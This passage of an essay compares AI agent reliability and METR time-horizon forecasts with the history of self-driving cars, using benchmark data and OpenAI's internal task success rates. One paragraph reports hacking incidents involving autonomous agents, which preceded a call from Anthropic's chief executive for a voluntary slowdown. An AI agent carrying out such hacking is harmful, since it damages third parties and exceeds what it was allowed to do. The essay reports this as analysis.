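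*From Determinism to Delegation* treats this formula as an upper bound because errors are often linked, but it doesn't seem to be an upper bound in general. If an agent's errors cluster in a few bad runs, more of its runs will have no errors, so it will complete more tasks than the formula predicts. An agent that corrects its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts, as will a car that drifts slightly out of its lane and steers back.

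In experiments, success rates fall steeply on longer tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested two models from 2025 on simulated physical tasks of four lengths. The success rate of OpenAI's model fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest, and Anthropic's fell from 96% to 4%. Newer models would probably do much better, but the pattern resembles the one in the driving tests, where small errors led a car into situations it had rarely seen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors build up over long periods as an open research question.

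We can learn little from METR's time horizons about how AI agents perform when mistakes do serious harm. According to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, very few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none involves other autonomous agents. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test loses some time, but the same mistake at a company could mean losing the file.

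As with Cruise, one rare failure can slow a whole AI company, and perhaps its competitors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that several hacking incidents involving autonomous agents preceded a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown in 2026. OpenAI says its researchers put more effort into safety after one of these incidents.

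### From benchmark gains to deployment

The opposite argument is that if horizons on benchmarks double every few months, AI will soon do most office work, and the slow progress of cars is irrelevant. Cotra's experience is a good reason to take this argument seriously. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours only weeks later, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. Musk's forecasts for driving, by contrast, were too optimistic.

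OpenAI's records offer a rare chance to compare benchmarks with work that a company needed. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives approximate time horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon, March 2026 | Horizon, October 2026 |
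|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks, but it was much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may come from how the two organisations estimate the time a task takes a person, because METR's testers, unlike an employee, don't know the project.

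At 80%, the horizon hardly grew. This result is fragile because it relies on tasks much shorter than those in the data. If the March figure for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, and if it had been 12%, the horizon would not have grown at all. The result does agree with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. If Naam is right, METR's expectation that high and low success rates improve together may not hold for real work.

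The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model on the result. David Rein of METR says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that easy checking is one reason METR measures software tasks. Lee (2026) says in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that many real tasks depend on other people, have changing goals, and end without agreement on whether they were done well.

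People are using the agents anyway. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of computing on them per day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Deployment can be fast where researchers can check the work and drop it if it fails. But spending doesn't measure how much useful work they get. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic found that staff believed the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, the company's benchmark scores had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the staff may have overestimated the gain, as the programmers in the earlier trial did.

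### What carries over from driving

A forecaster can expect a similar gap between demonstration and product in any job where a single failure can do serious damage and nobody can catch it in time. In such jobs, as in driving, the failures that matter are too rare to appear in a test of a few hundred tasks, so a developer will find many of them only after deployment.

Doubling times from driving don't show how fast AI is improving at accounting or scientific research. Even within driving, they range from less than a year on the tracker's recent figures to decades for automatic brakes, a more than 30-fold difference.

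A better forecast would start with the failure rate that is acceptable for a job. Suppose an agent that pays invoices gets 1 in 100 wrong, but its employer can accept only 1 in 10,000. The agent's error rate must then fall a hundredfold. At one doubling every 20 months, METR's figure for Tesla, that would take about 11 years. If the agent's time horizon doubled every four months and METR's curve held at very high success rates, it would take about two and a half years.

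But one error in 100 might be acceptable today if an employee approves every payment above $1,000 and the company can easily recover smaller ones. Robotaxi companies can make similar changes by restricting where their cars drive or adding remote assistance, but they have no equivalent of holding a payment until someone has looked at it.
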